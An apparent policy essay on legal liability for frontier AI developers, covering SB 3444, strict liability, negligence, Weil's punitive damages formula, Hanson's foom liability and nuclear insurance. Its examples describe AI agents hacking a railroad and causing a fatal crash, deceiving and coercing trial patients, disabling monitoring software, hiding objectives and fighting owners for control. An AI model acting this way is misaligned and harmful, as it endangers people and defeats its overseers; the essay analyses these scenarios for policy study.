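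Some models have more than one developer, for instance when one company fine-tunes a model that another trained. The bill would make both jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full damages from either. Suppose a court awards $4 billion and finds that the fine-tuning company caused 80% of the harm and the original developer 20%. If the fine-tuning company has only $1 billion, the original developer must pay the other $3 billion, although its own share would have been $800 million. This protects victims and gives the original developer a good reason to find out who is modifying its model and whether they could pay for an accident.

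For five years, developers that release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants cause. The drafting is unclear, because another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm without mentioning foreseeability or a time limit. The Future of Life Institute's summary suggests that the five years are meant as a limit.

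The bill adds up the deaths that a developer's models cause over any 12 months, so they do not have to happen in one event. If hundreds of millions of people ask a company's models about medicines, and bad answers lead to 100 separate deaths in a year, the company has caused a catastrophe by this definition. It may be reasonable to make the company pay for these deaths, but they are very different from the institute's example of a bioweapon.

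### One accident under each rule

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to speed up its shipments. Nobody tells the agent to break any rules, but it breaks into a railroad's control system to move the company's trains ahead, and two trains collide in a town. The crash kills 150 people and does $2 billion in damage.

The developer had published its safety protocol and its report. But it had skipped a $2 million test of how the agent behaves under time pressure, because the team assumed that results from an older model still applied. Skipping the test was careless but not reckless, because nobody at the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

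American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, which puts the total loss at about $3.95 billion. Under the cost-benefit standard for negligence, the developer should have run the test if it would have cut the chance of such an accident by more than about one in 2,000.

| Rule | What the families must prove against the developer | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, if the skipped test was not in the published protocol | Intent or recklessness | No |
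| SB 3444, if the skipped test was in the protocol | Negligence | Yes if they prove it, unless the developer qualifies for immunity another way |
| Ordinary negligence | That skipping the test was careless and that running it would have prevented the crash | Yes if they prove both |
| The Future of Life Institute's bill | That the model caused the crash and the harm reached the threshold | Yes, even if it had run every test |

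Under SB 3444, a developer that promised in its protocol to run the test and then didn't run it loses its immunity, unless it has an agreement with a federal agency or one of the other substitutes. If it never mentioned the test, it is immune, so a developer's lawyers would have good reason to keep the protocol short. When the developer is immune, the families can still sue the freight company or the railroad, but only if one of those was careless too. Otherwise the families, their insurers and public programs bear the loss.

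Under SB 3444, the developer would be better off for having caused a larger accident. If the crash had killed 90 people, injured nobody else and done $900 million in damage, it would not have been a critical harm. The immunity would not apply, and the developer could owe about $2 billion for its carelessness, whereas it owes nothing for the crash that killed 150. The institute's bill also has a threshold, but crossing it leaves the developer worse off.

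Under ordinary negligence law, a compromise between the two bills, the families would have trouble winning even though the developer was careless, because they must prove that the test would have prevented the crash. Courts generally ask whether that is more likely than not. If the test had only a 40% chance of revealing the agent's behavior, the families lose, even though a 40% chance of preventing a $3.95 billion disaster was obviously worth $2 million. Because the developer never ran the test, the families also have to infer from its records what the test would have shown.

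Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes an easier form of negligence claim in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggests that when a model does something closely resembling a serious crime, courts should let a jury infer that the developer was careless, or make the developer prove that it was not. The families of the people who died in the crash could then start their case from the break-in. This developer would probably lose because it would have to explain the missing test, but a developer that had run every reasonable test could still win.

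### Why the law makes some activities pay without fault

Strict liability for dangerous activities is much older than AI. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from an English mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. American courts apply similar rules to blasting and storing explosives.

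To decide which activities qualify, courts often turn to the Restatements, summaries of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes. The Second Restatement, whose relevant volume appeared in 1977, lists six factors:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
4. how common the activity is
5. whether it is inappropriate to the place where people carry it on
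6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Restatement's commentary says that if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion, an activity can be abnormally dangerous even when the likelihood is slight. A developer therefore can't win on the first factor just by showing that a catastrophe is unlikely, just as a low probability did not settle the matter for the Trinity physicists. The third factor also counts against developers, at least for now, because the break-ins of 2026 showed that careful companies do not yet know how to make a capable agent reliably harmless.

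The fourth factor, common usage, is more favorable to developers. More people use AI every year, and under the newer Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability altogether. The institute answers that only a few companies develop frontier models, however many people use them. Ramakrishnan expects the number of developers with highly dangerous models to grow, which would weaken that answer. He also points out that courts have usually refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger had to be inherent in the activity and could not come from someone's misuse of a gun. American judges are therefore unlikely to adopt strict liability for frontier models on their own, so the institute wants legislatures to declare it.

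The best economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In a 1980 article, he compared how negligence and strict liability affect the amount of care people take and how much of a risky activity they do. Both rules can lead people to take reasonable precautions. Under negligence, they do so to avoid liability. Under strict liability, they do so because each precaution saves them more in expected damages than it costs. But careful people pay no damages under negligence, so they have no financial reason to consider the risk that remains. For example, a truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians in danger, but no court would consider whether the scenery justified the added risk.

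Suppose a developer has run every reasonable test, and releasing its new model would still carry a 1% chance of an accident like the train crash. The expected harm to other people is about $40 million. The release would earn the developer $30 million and benefit nobody else. Under negligence the developer releases the model, even though the expected harm exceeds its gain by about $10 million, because it will not have to pay for an accident it took reasonable care to prevent. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose about $10 million, so it keeps the model back or waits until it is safer. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a steam engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack, an English judge reasoned that if a machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. A commentary by LawAI, a research institute for AI law, makes the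 same argument about frontier AI.

Shavell's argument also offers a way to test whether developers believe their own estimates of the risk. If the chance of the train crash were one in a million, strict liability would add about $4,000 to the expected cost of the release. A developer who says the risk is that small but that strict liability would make the release unaffordable needs to explain why. The reason may be that juries blame models for harm they did not cause, or that insurers charge far more than the expected loss for risks they don't understand. But these are complaints about courts and insurers, and a developer who relies on them should be able to support a version of strict liability that addresses them.

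Gabriel Weil goes further than Shavell and claims that negligence law cannot deal at all with harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is unreasonably high. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is right that courts can do this, but a drug that nobody should take is an easy case. It would be much harder to persuade a jury that a company should never have released a model that millions of people find useful, especially when the plaintiff could instead argue that the company should have run a $2 million test.

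### The case against strict liability

In the example of the release that earned $30 million, only the developer benefited. Suppose the release also gives other people $25 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as scientific discoveries that anyone may use. The total benefit is then $55 million and the expected harm is still $40 million, so the release is worthwhile. Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $10 million and does not go ahead. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, because developers bear all the costs but receive only some of the benefits, and a technology with so many uses probably has large benefits that its makers cannot capture.

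Shavell and Weil would answer this by having the government subsidize developers for the benefits they can't capture, while still making them pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not correct particular decisions about what a model may do. If a company has to pay whenever someone misuses its model's advice about safe doses of a medicine, it will make the model refuse to answer, however large the subsidy. A subsidy would have to reward specific abilities in specific situations, which no legislature could realistically manage.

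This objection is much weaker against a law that applies only to catastrophes. Advice about doses will not kill 100 people at once, so a developer worried only about mass deaths can let its models answer questions about doses. But the institute's rule adds up deaths over 12 months, so the problem returns for any company with enough users. Limiting the law to single events, or to series of deaths with the same cause, would remove most of the difficulty. Capping damages would also reduce developers' losses, even if courts deducted nothing for benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with only the developer liable.

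Misuse is a harder problem for strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a beginner who learns enough programming from a model to steal money from a digital wallet. Nobody would expect a human programming teacher to repay the victim. Some supporters of strict liability would therefore apply it only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously is surely abnormally dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is useful both to attackers and to the people defending the grid.

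The institute avoids this question by drawing its line at the size of the harm. Judges can count deaths more easily than they can classify abilities, but the developer's liability then depends partly on luck. If the beginner in Ramakrishnan's example takes down a hospital network instead of a wallet, the developer whose model taught him programming might owe billions. The developer would be liable only if it legally caused the harm, and a court might find ordinary programming lessons too remote a cause, but the bill would be better if it said so. Strict liability for misuse is easier to defend when the misuse involves a weapon of mass destruction. Few legitimate users need a model's help to make nerve gas, and a developer that cannot prevent its model from giving such help has a reason to delay the release.

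Models with published weights are the hardest case. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it can do none of these things, and strangers can remove the model's safeguards. Holding the developer liable for the next five years follows from Shavell's argument, because publishing is the last decision it controls. But published weights also let independent researchers study how models work, and they reduce the power of the largest companies. Ramakrishnan adds that when dangerous hacking tools are already widespread, publishing another model may help defenders more than attackers. Negligence law can take that into account, unlike the institute's bill.

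Five years of strict liability could well stop American companies with enough assets to be worth suing from publishing frontier weights. Whether that would make Americans safer depends partly on foreign developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. An Illinois court could order a developer in China to pay damages, but it could not easily collect them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the same problem in reverse, where a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. Local law applies to that company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is liable.

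Strict liability weakens one reason developers might avoid investigating dangers, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating because whatever they find may become evidence against them. But under strict liability, a developer must compensate victims whether or not it was careless, so evidence of carelessness doesn't increase the compensation it owes. Investigating may also let it find a problem in time to prevent the harm and owe nothing. The results could still count against it if a court considered punitive damages.

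### Other rules between the two bills

Most other proposals fall between these two. The closest to SB 3444 is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would publish documents on how the AI works and where it is likely to fail. Developers who acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct would lose the protection. Lummis' bill is easier to defend than SB 3444, because a doctor with good documentation can check a diagnosis before a patient is hurt, whereas the people in the town where the trains collided had no chance to check anything.

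The AI LEAD Act, a Senate proposal of the same year, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue over defective designs and missing warnings. In design cases, American courts usually ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was careless, even though product liability is often called strict. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to its strict liability bill, would have courts consider how well a developer had tested its model and let them draw conclusions against a developer that had not kept its test records for six years. In the train accident, the skipped test would be good evidence of a defect. The freight company could also have to pay if its use of the agent was a legal cause of the crash.

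The European Union has gone further than any American legislature. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, including AI. Victims must still show that a defect caused their harm, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence, presume a defect if it refuses, and ease the burden of proof where the technology is too complex for a victim to explain. The families in the train accident would have a good claim under these rules. The railroad could not recover its own losses, because the directive does not cover damage to property used only for business. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It generally lets a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge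 of the time, a defense that developers of unpredictable models will try.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's or user's fault had caused what the AI did. The families would struggle to prove that link for the skipped test. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so Europeans who cannot show a defect must rely on their own country's negligence law.

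### Why a contract cannot waive a stranger's claim

The freight company's contract with the developer may bar the company from suing for more than a year's fees. The families in the town are not party to that contract, so it does not limit their claims.

The freight company may also have agreed to indemnify the developer for any damages the developer owes to others. This does not reduce the families' claims either. If they win $1.95 billion from the developer, the developer can demand that sum from the freight company. But if the freight company has only $50 million, the developer recovers at most that and bears the rest. The indemnity matters more in accidents small enough for the customer to afford the damages. The customer then bears the cost, so the developer has less reason to test or repair the model.

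The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would cancel indemnities of this kind. It would also prevent developers from using their terms of service to limit claims under the bill or force victims into private arbitration. That matters because many people in the town will have accepted some AI company's terms in order to use a chatbot. But read literally, the indemnity clause would also cancel developers' liability insurance, because it applies to any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the bill. The drafters presumably did not intend this and should add an exception.

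A legislature, unlike a contract, can take away a stranger's right to sue before any harm occurs. SB 3444 would do this to anyone a frontier model might kill or injure in a catastrophe. Lawmakers have sometimes had good reasons for this, but they have usually given the victims something in return. When Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits in 1986, it also created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines, whereas SB 3444 creates no fund.

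## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for risks too large to compensate

The Future of Life Institute's bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue without proving carelessness, but they could still collect only what the developer has. Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for both the accident and the catastrophe it risked. The developer would owe less for a less likely catastrophe, but it would still owe something.

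### The judgment-proof problem

As Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a person who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Companies have the same incentive. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. If the possible harm grew to $10 trillion, the developer's expected loss would stay the same.

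Strict liability can make such a developer less careful than negligence would. Suppose a safeguard costs $80 million and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It prevents $500 million in expected harm, so the developer should buy it. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's own expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. That saves the developer less than the safeguard costs, so it doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so buying the safeguard saves it the full $100 million. But negligence creates this incentive only if a court would know about the safeguard and expect a reasonable developer to use it.

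The largest developers could pay for a fairly big disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses a $20 billion judgment as its test because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that. Anthropic had several times as much on hand in October. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers making firms prove they can pay before they take a risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for rival developers to share whatever one of them could not pay. Even so, five developers worth $100 billion each could cover only half of a $1 trillion loss.

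Nobody could sue after human extinction, and the loss would also be hard to value under American law. In almost every state, relatives can claim for what they lost through a death and for what the victim suffered beforehand, but nobody can claim for the value of the victim's life to the victim. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil points out that the damages for a quick and painless extinction would logically be zero. He doubts that any court would apply the rule so literally, but he still wants legislatures to change it.

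Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it favored "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" over enforcement before any harm. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replied that such a rule cannot deter companies from risking extinction, a risk that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had publicly acknowledged. Weil is right, so a company that takes extinction seriously can't offer liability after the event as its solution to that risk.

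### How the charge would work

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the company that deployed the system could not have been confident that it would misbehave only in this limited way. A system that deceives people to fill a trial might have done something much worse elsewhere.

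Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky made an economic argument for them in 1998. They argued that a polluter that gets caught only one time in four should pay four times the harm when caught, so that on average it pays for all the damage. A developer whose model causes an uninsurable catastrophe resembles a polluter that never gets caught, so Weil would have courts award the punitive damages after smaller accidents instead.

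Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for the award to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, estimated as of the time the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the system can be expected to cause.
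- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose N is $1 billion, as in the example of the $100 billion developer, and the model will on average cause 20 smaller accidents of the relevant kind. Each does $5 million in harm to one plaintiff, so CP / CT is one-twentieth. If the accidents all have the same elasticity, EP / EA is 1, and the punitive damages are $50 million per accident. Including compensation, the developer expects to pay $1.1 billion over the 20 accidents, which equals all the harm it should expect to cause, large and small. The $80 million safeguard would now save the developer $500 million in punitive damages, so buying it would save money overall.

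These results depend heavily on the probability the jury assigns to the catastrophe. If the jury thinks it was one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, N becomes $10 billion and each accident costs $500 million in punitive damages. If the jury thinks it was one in 10,000, each accident costs only $5 million. The safeguard then saves the developer $50 million, which is less than its price, so the developer doesn't buy it.

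In the clinical trial example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), a hundred patients each suffer $100,000 in harm, and the jury finds that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $2 billion, which is divided among the patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages. This makes the developer pay for the entire risk after one accident, which is correct only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen. If there was a 50% chance of one, the developer's expected punitive damages would be only $1 billion for imposing a $2 billion risk.

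The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm someone could have expected beforehand. The even chance halves CT, which doubles each patient's award. But Weil suggests that courts could count the harm the system has done, since its owner would presumably withdraw it after it misbehaved. That shortcut undercharges developers whose accidents are rare, and large awards are most needed for their risks.

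### Precautions that prevent only small accidents

Without the elasticities, the formula would charge developers punitive damages for accidents that have little to do with catastrophic risk. An agent that misreads a decimal point and an agent that disables its own monitoring software could each cost a customer $5 million. Better arithmetic would prevent the first accident but do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, while a safeguard that stops agents from disabling their monitoring software might also prevent a catastrophe.

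Weil sets the elasticity at 1 if precautions that halve the small harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and at 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. Suppose that ten of the 20 accidents in the earlier example have an elasticity of 1 and the other ten have an elasticity of 0.2, so that the average is 0.6. The punitive damages are then about $83 million for each accident in the first group and $17 million for each in the second. The total is still $1 billion, but most of it is now charged for the accidents that reveal a serious danger.

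The formula also limits what a developer can gain by preventing small accidents alone. If it cuts the number of accidents from 20 to 10 but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double to $100 million. The developer avoids paying ordinary compensation for the accidents it prevents, but its expected punitive damages stay at $1 billion until it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

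Weil admits that this protection disappears if the developer eliminates small accidents entirely, because nobody is left to sue. This could be especially dangerous if a developer penalizes a model for every minor deception until the model deceives only when deception is likely to succeed. Recorded accidents would fall while the danger grew. The worry is plausible, since Anthropic has already told investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives.

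### Estimating the risk in court

Juries already set damages for pain, and Weil expects them to handle catastrophic risk in much the same way, by listening to opposing experts and choosing a figure. As in a recklessness case, they would judge the specific system, not AI as a whole, and ask what risk a reasonable person would have seen in it when the developer released it.

Tests of the model could help estimate N. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would do it. If the first chance is 10%, the second is one in 1,000 and the harm is $1 trillion, that route adds $100 million to N. Weil treats the sum over all the routes as a minimum because the tests will miss some routes. The incidents of 2026 support this, since Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect such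 severe misalignment.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from court to court, so developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. Weil replies on AXRP that varying estimates are tolerable as long as juries do not consistently estimate too high or too low.

However, errors this large do not cancel out. If half of all juries set the probability ten times too high and the other half ten times too low, the average award in the 20-accident example would be about $252 million, five times the correct amount. Developers would then give up some releases that were worth the risk. Courts could reduce the problem by publishing their estimates and following earlier ones, but awards under Weil's proposal would be badly miscalibrated at first.

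His better reply is that any policy for reducing a risk assumes something about how large the risk is. A regulator's task is easier in one respect, because it only needs to know whether the risk is above a threshold. If the $80 million safeguard is worth requiring whenever the chance of the catastrophe exceeds about one in 6,000, the regulator should require it whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100. But the regulator also has to know that the safeguard exists, whereas liability leaves developers to find it.

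Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits in general could discourage developers from looking for dangers. Weil's proposal may have this effect, because an alarming test result could raise N by billions. Weil would also hold developers responsible for risks they should have known about, but a jury cannot easily tell what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

Hindsight creates another difficulty. Weil says the accident should not raise the estimate of N, because the developer did not know about it when it made its decision. He also sees an advantage in the jury being able to learn from how the system failed. These claims are compatible, since an accident may reveal something the developer should have noticed beforehand. But jurors would find it hard to consider what the accident reveals without also counting the fact that it happened, especially if, like the people in Kneer and Machery's experiments,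 they see more negligence when the outcome is worse.

### Malice, recklessness and due process

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would drop that requirement, so even a developer who took every reasonable precaution would pay for the remaining risk. He argues that the need for deterrence depends on whether compensation is too small, not on how badly the defendant behaved.

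Many lawyers believe that punitive damages also express society's condemnation. On that view, a court should not declare that a careful developer deserves punishment. A legislature could largely meet this objection by calling the payment a charge for imposing risk and sending most of it to the public. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, already suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund. Directing money away from the plaintiff would also avoid giving $20 million to a patient with a $100,000 injury when almost everyone on Earth faced the same catastrophic risk.

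The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1. He answers that some precedents allow high ratios. His strongest is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage if it had succeeded.

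But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said that the relevant potential harm is harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. In an extinction, each plaintiff would be one victim among eight billion. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the court by giving developers fair notice of what they could owe. Notice would help with the ratio, but not with the objection about people outside the case. A charge payable to the state would probably have a better chance than a private award.

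Weil does not expect courts to make these changes on their own, because they have mostly ignored Polinsky and Shavell. Legislatures could make them, but he concedes on AXRP that their changes to tort law almost always limit liability. He hopes that making companies pay for harm will look moderate once politicians are seriously debating bans and pauses. Politicians were seriously debating both by the fall of 2026, and the Trump administration was also calling for AI companies to be liable for what they build.

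### Catastrophes without warning and defendants out of reach

Weil's proposal depends on near misses, which he calls warning shots. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the biggest judgment a developer could pay, because the damages for each near miss have to cover only one-thousandth of the cost. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the harm can be only ten times as large as that judgment.

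For extinction, even 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would be far too few. At $13 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $104 quadrillion, so a developer worth $100 billion could pay its share only if there were more than a million near misses for every extinction. Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The developer would owe $104 billion, slightly more than it is worth. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would owe $104 trillion and again be judgment-proof.

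The threat would still deter developers somewhat. If the model has an even chance of a near miss, the developer has an even chance of losing the whole company, which should worry it far more than a one in 1,000 chance. But if the award would ruin the developer either way, it saves nothing by making extinction ten times less likely. Weil's proposal therefore charges developers the right amount for moderate risks but deters the largest ones only crudely.

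When Weil made this proposal, near misses were mostly hypothetical. Four developers have since disclosed that their agents broke into outside systems, which is good evidence that at least some dangerous behavior appears first in small incidents. But there may be no such incidents before a model helps someone start a pandemic, and if an attempt fails without injuring anyone, no one has a reason to sue. Weil says his proposal can work even if near misses are rare or never happen, as long as developers think they are likely. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

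Trout would charge developers a fee for each training run, which would not depend on an accident happening first. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. It could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, which would reduce the temptation to play down the danger. Weil prefers liability because models of equal size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. That is a fair criticism of a tax on computing power alone. But a developer would pay Trout's fee even if its first accident were the catastrophe itself, and for extinction that advantage probably outweighs the loss of precision.

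Private lawsuits can do little about a developer with no assets in the country where it causes harm. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would sign one. If governments took over AI development, they could usually claim immunity, and officials respond less to damages than companies do.

Lawsuits also don't cover the harm a developer does by making its rivals hurry. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and OpenAI's next system hurts somebody. The victim could sue OpenAI but could not plausibly sue Meta. Under Weil's proposal, a developer would therefore not pay damages for most of the risk it adds by competing.

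### Hanson's earlier formula

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil did. He was less worried about AI than many others and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. His concern was "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he suggested strict liability, required insurance, and damages of

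D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is what the developer owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both chosen by lawmakers. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, so it differs from Weil's N. Hanson lists eight signs: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others.

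Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3, and an agent with four of these signs does $1 million in harm. Its developer owes $2 million × 3⁴, or $162 million. With a fifth sign, it owes $486 million. Because of M, the award can be large even if the harm is trivial, whereas under Weil's formula a trivial harm leads to a very small award.

Hanson's jury never has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is an advantage. Weil objects, correctly, that many of the signs are matters of degree, that they do not all deserve equal weight, and that raising F to the power of N is arbitrary. Even so, a predictable formula that is roughly right might deter better than a precise one whose inputs nobody can agree on. Weil told AXRP that he would welcome a simpler formula in a statute if someone could find a good enough one.

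### The Rhode Island bills

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil describes a Rhode Island bill he helped design. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent. The House version (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2025) would require the developer of a very large model to compensate injured people who were not its users if the model did something that would be a tort or crime for a human, and nobody between the developer and the victim intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. A Senate committee held the Senate version for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025).

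The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) is a revised version that drops the size threshold and also covers injured users. But it would also protect developers from liability, under existing law as well as under the bill, if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, objected that liability without fault removes the incentive to invest in safety. That is wrong for a developer who can pay, since every accident it prevents saves it money, but closer to the truth for a judgment-proof developer, as the $80 million safeguard showed.

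Neither version mentions punitive damages. Weil has not abandoned them, and he discussed them in a talk at Harvard in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). The bills include the part of his proposal that he considers easier to enact. Under either bill, a developer worth $100 billion would still have no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

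## Nuclear accident insurance and what it offers for AI

American power companies in the 1950s had the same problem as Weil's $100 billion developer, because a single reactor accident could cost a company far more than it owned. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes reactor owners buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents, and in return limits what they can owe. Its two aims were to make sure there would be money for victims and to remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the nuclear regulator by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). Several proposals for AI insurance borrow from the Act.

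### How the Act pays for an accident

The Act requires each nuclear site to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*, 2023). That amount is now $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, and its limit applies to the whole life of the site. The average single-reactor site paid about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

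If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They pay nothing toward this layer in advance. After an accident they owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total from both layers at about $16.3 billion, which is the ceiling on the industry's liability. An accident that did $20 billion in damage would use all of it:

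| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of the 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Congress, if it votes to | $3.7 billion |

The victims would not get this money quickly. The Act limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the owners could take nearly seven years to pay their share. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first. If damages exceed the ceiling, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief, but it doesn't specify a source of funding.

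The Act also directs claims to the reactor's owner, which lawyers call channeling. A family with a contaminated farm does not have to find out whether the operator, the builder or a pump manufacturer was at fault. After a severe radioactive release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, which brings the American rule close to Japan's liability without fault. Ordinary home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents, so most victims would have no other source of compensation. The drawback is that if a manufacturer's faulty pump causes an accident, others pay for the damage.

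The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. That was well within the first layer of coverage, so the second layer remains untested. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the two layers would provide at most about $48 billion for an American accident involving three reactors at one site. Fukushima would have exhausted both, since its damages have passed $90 billion.

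### The dispute over the ceiling

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two plants Duke Power was building in the Carolinas asked a federal court to strike down the ceiling, which was then $560 million. They won at first. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the trial judge held that the amount had no rational relation to the possible losses, that the limit encouraged carelessness, and that victims got nothing in return. He also thought it unfair for people hurt in an accident to bear the cost of something that benefited everyone.

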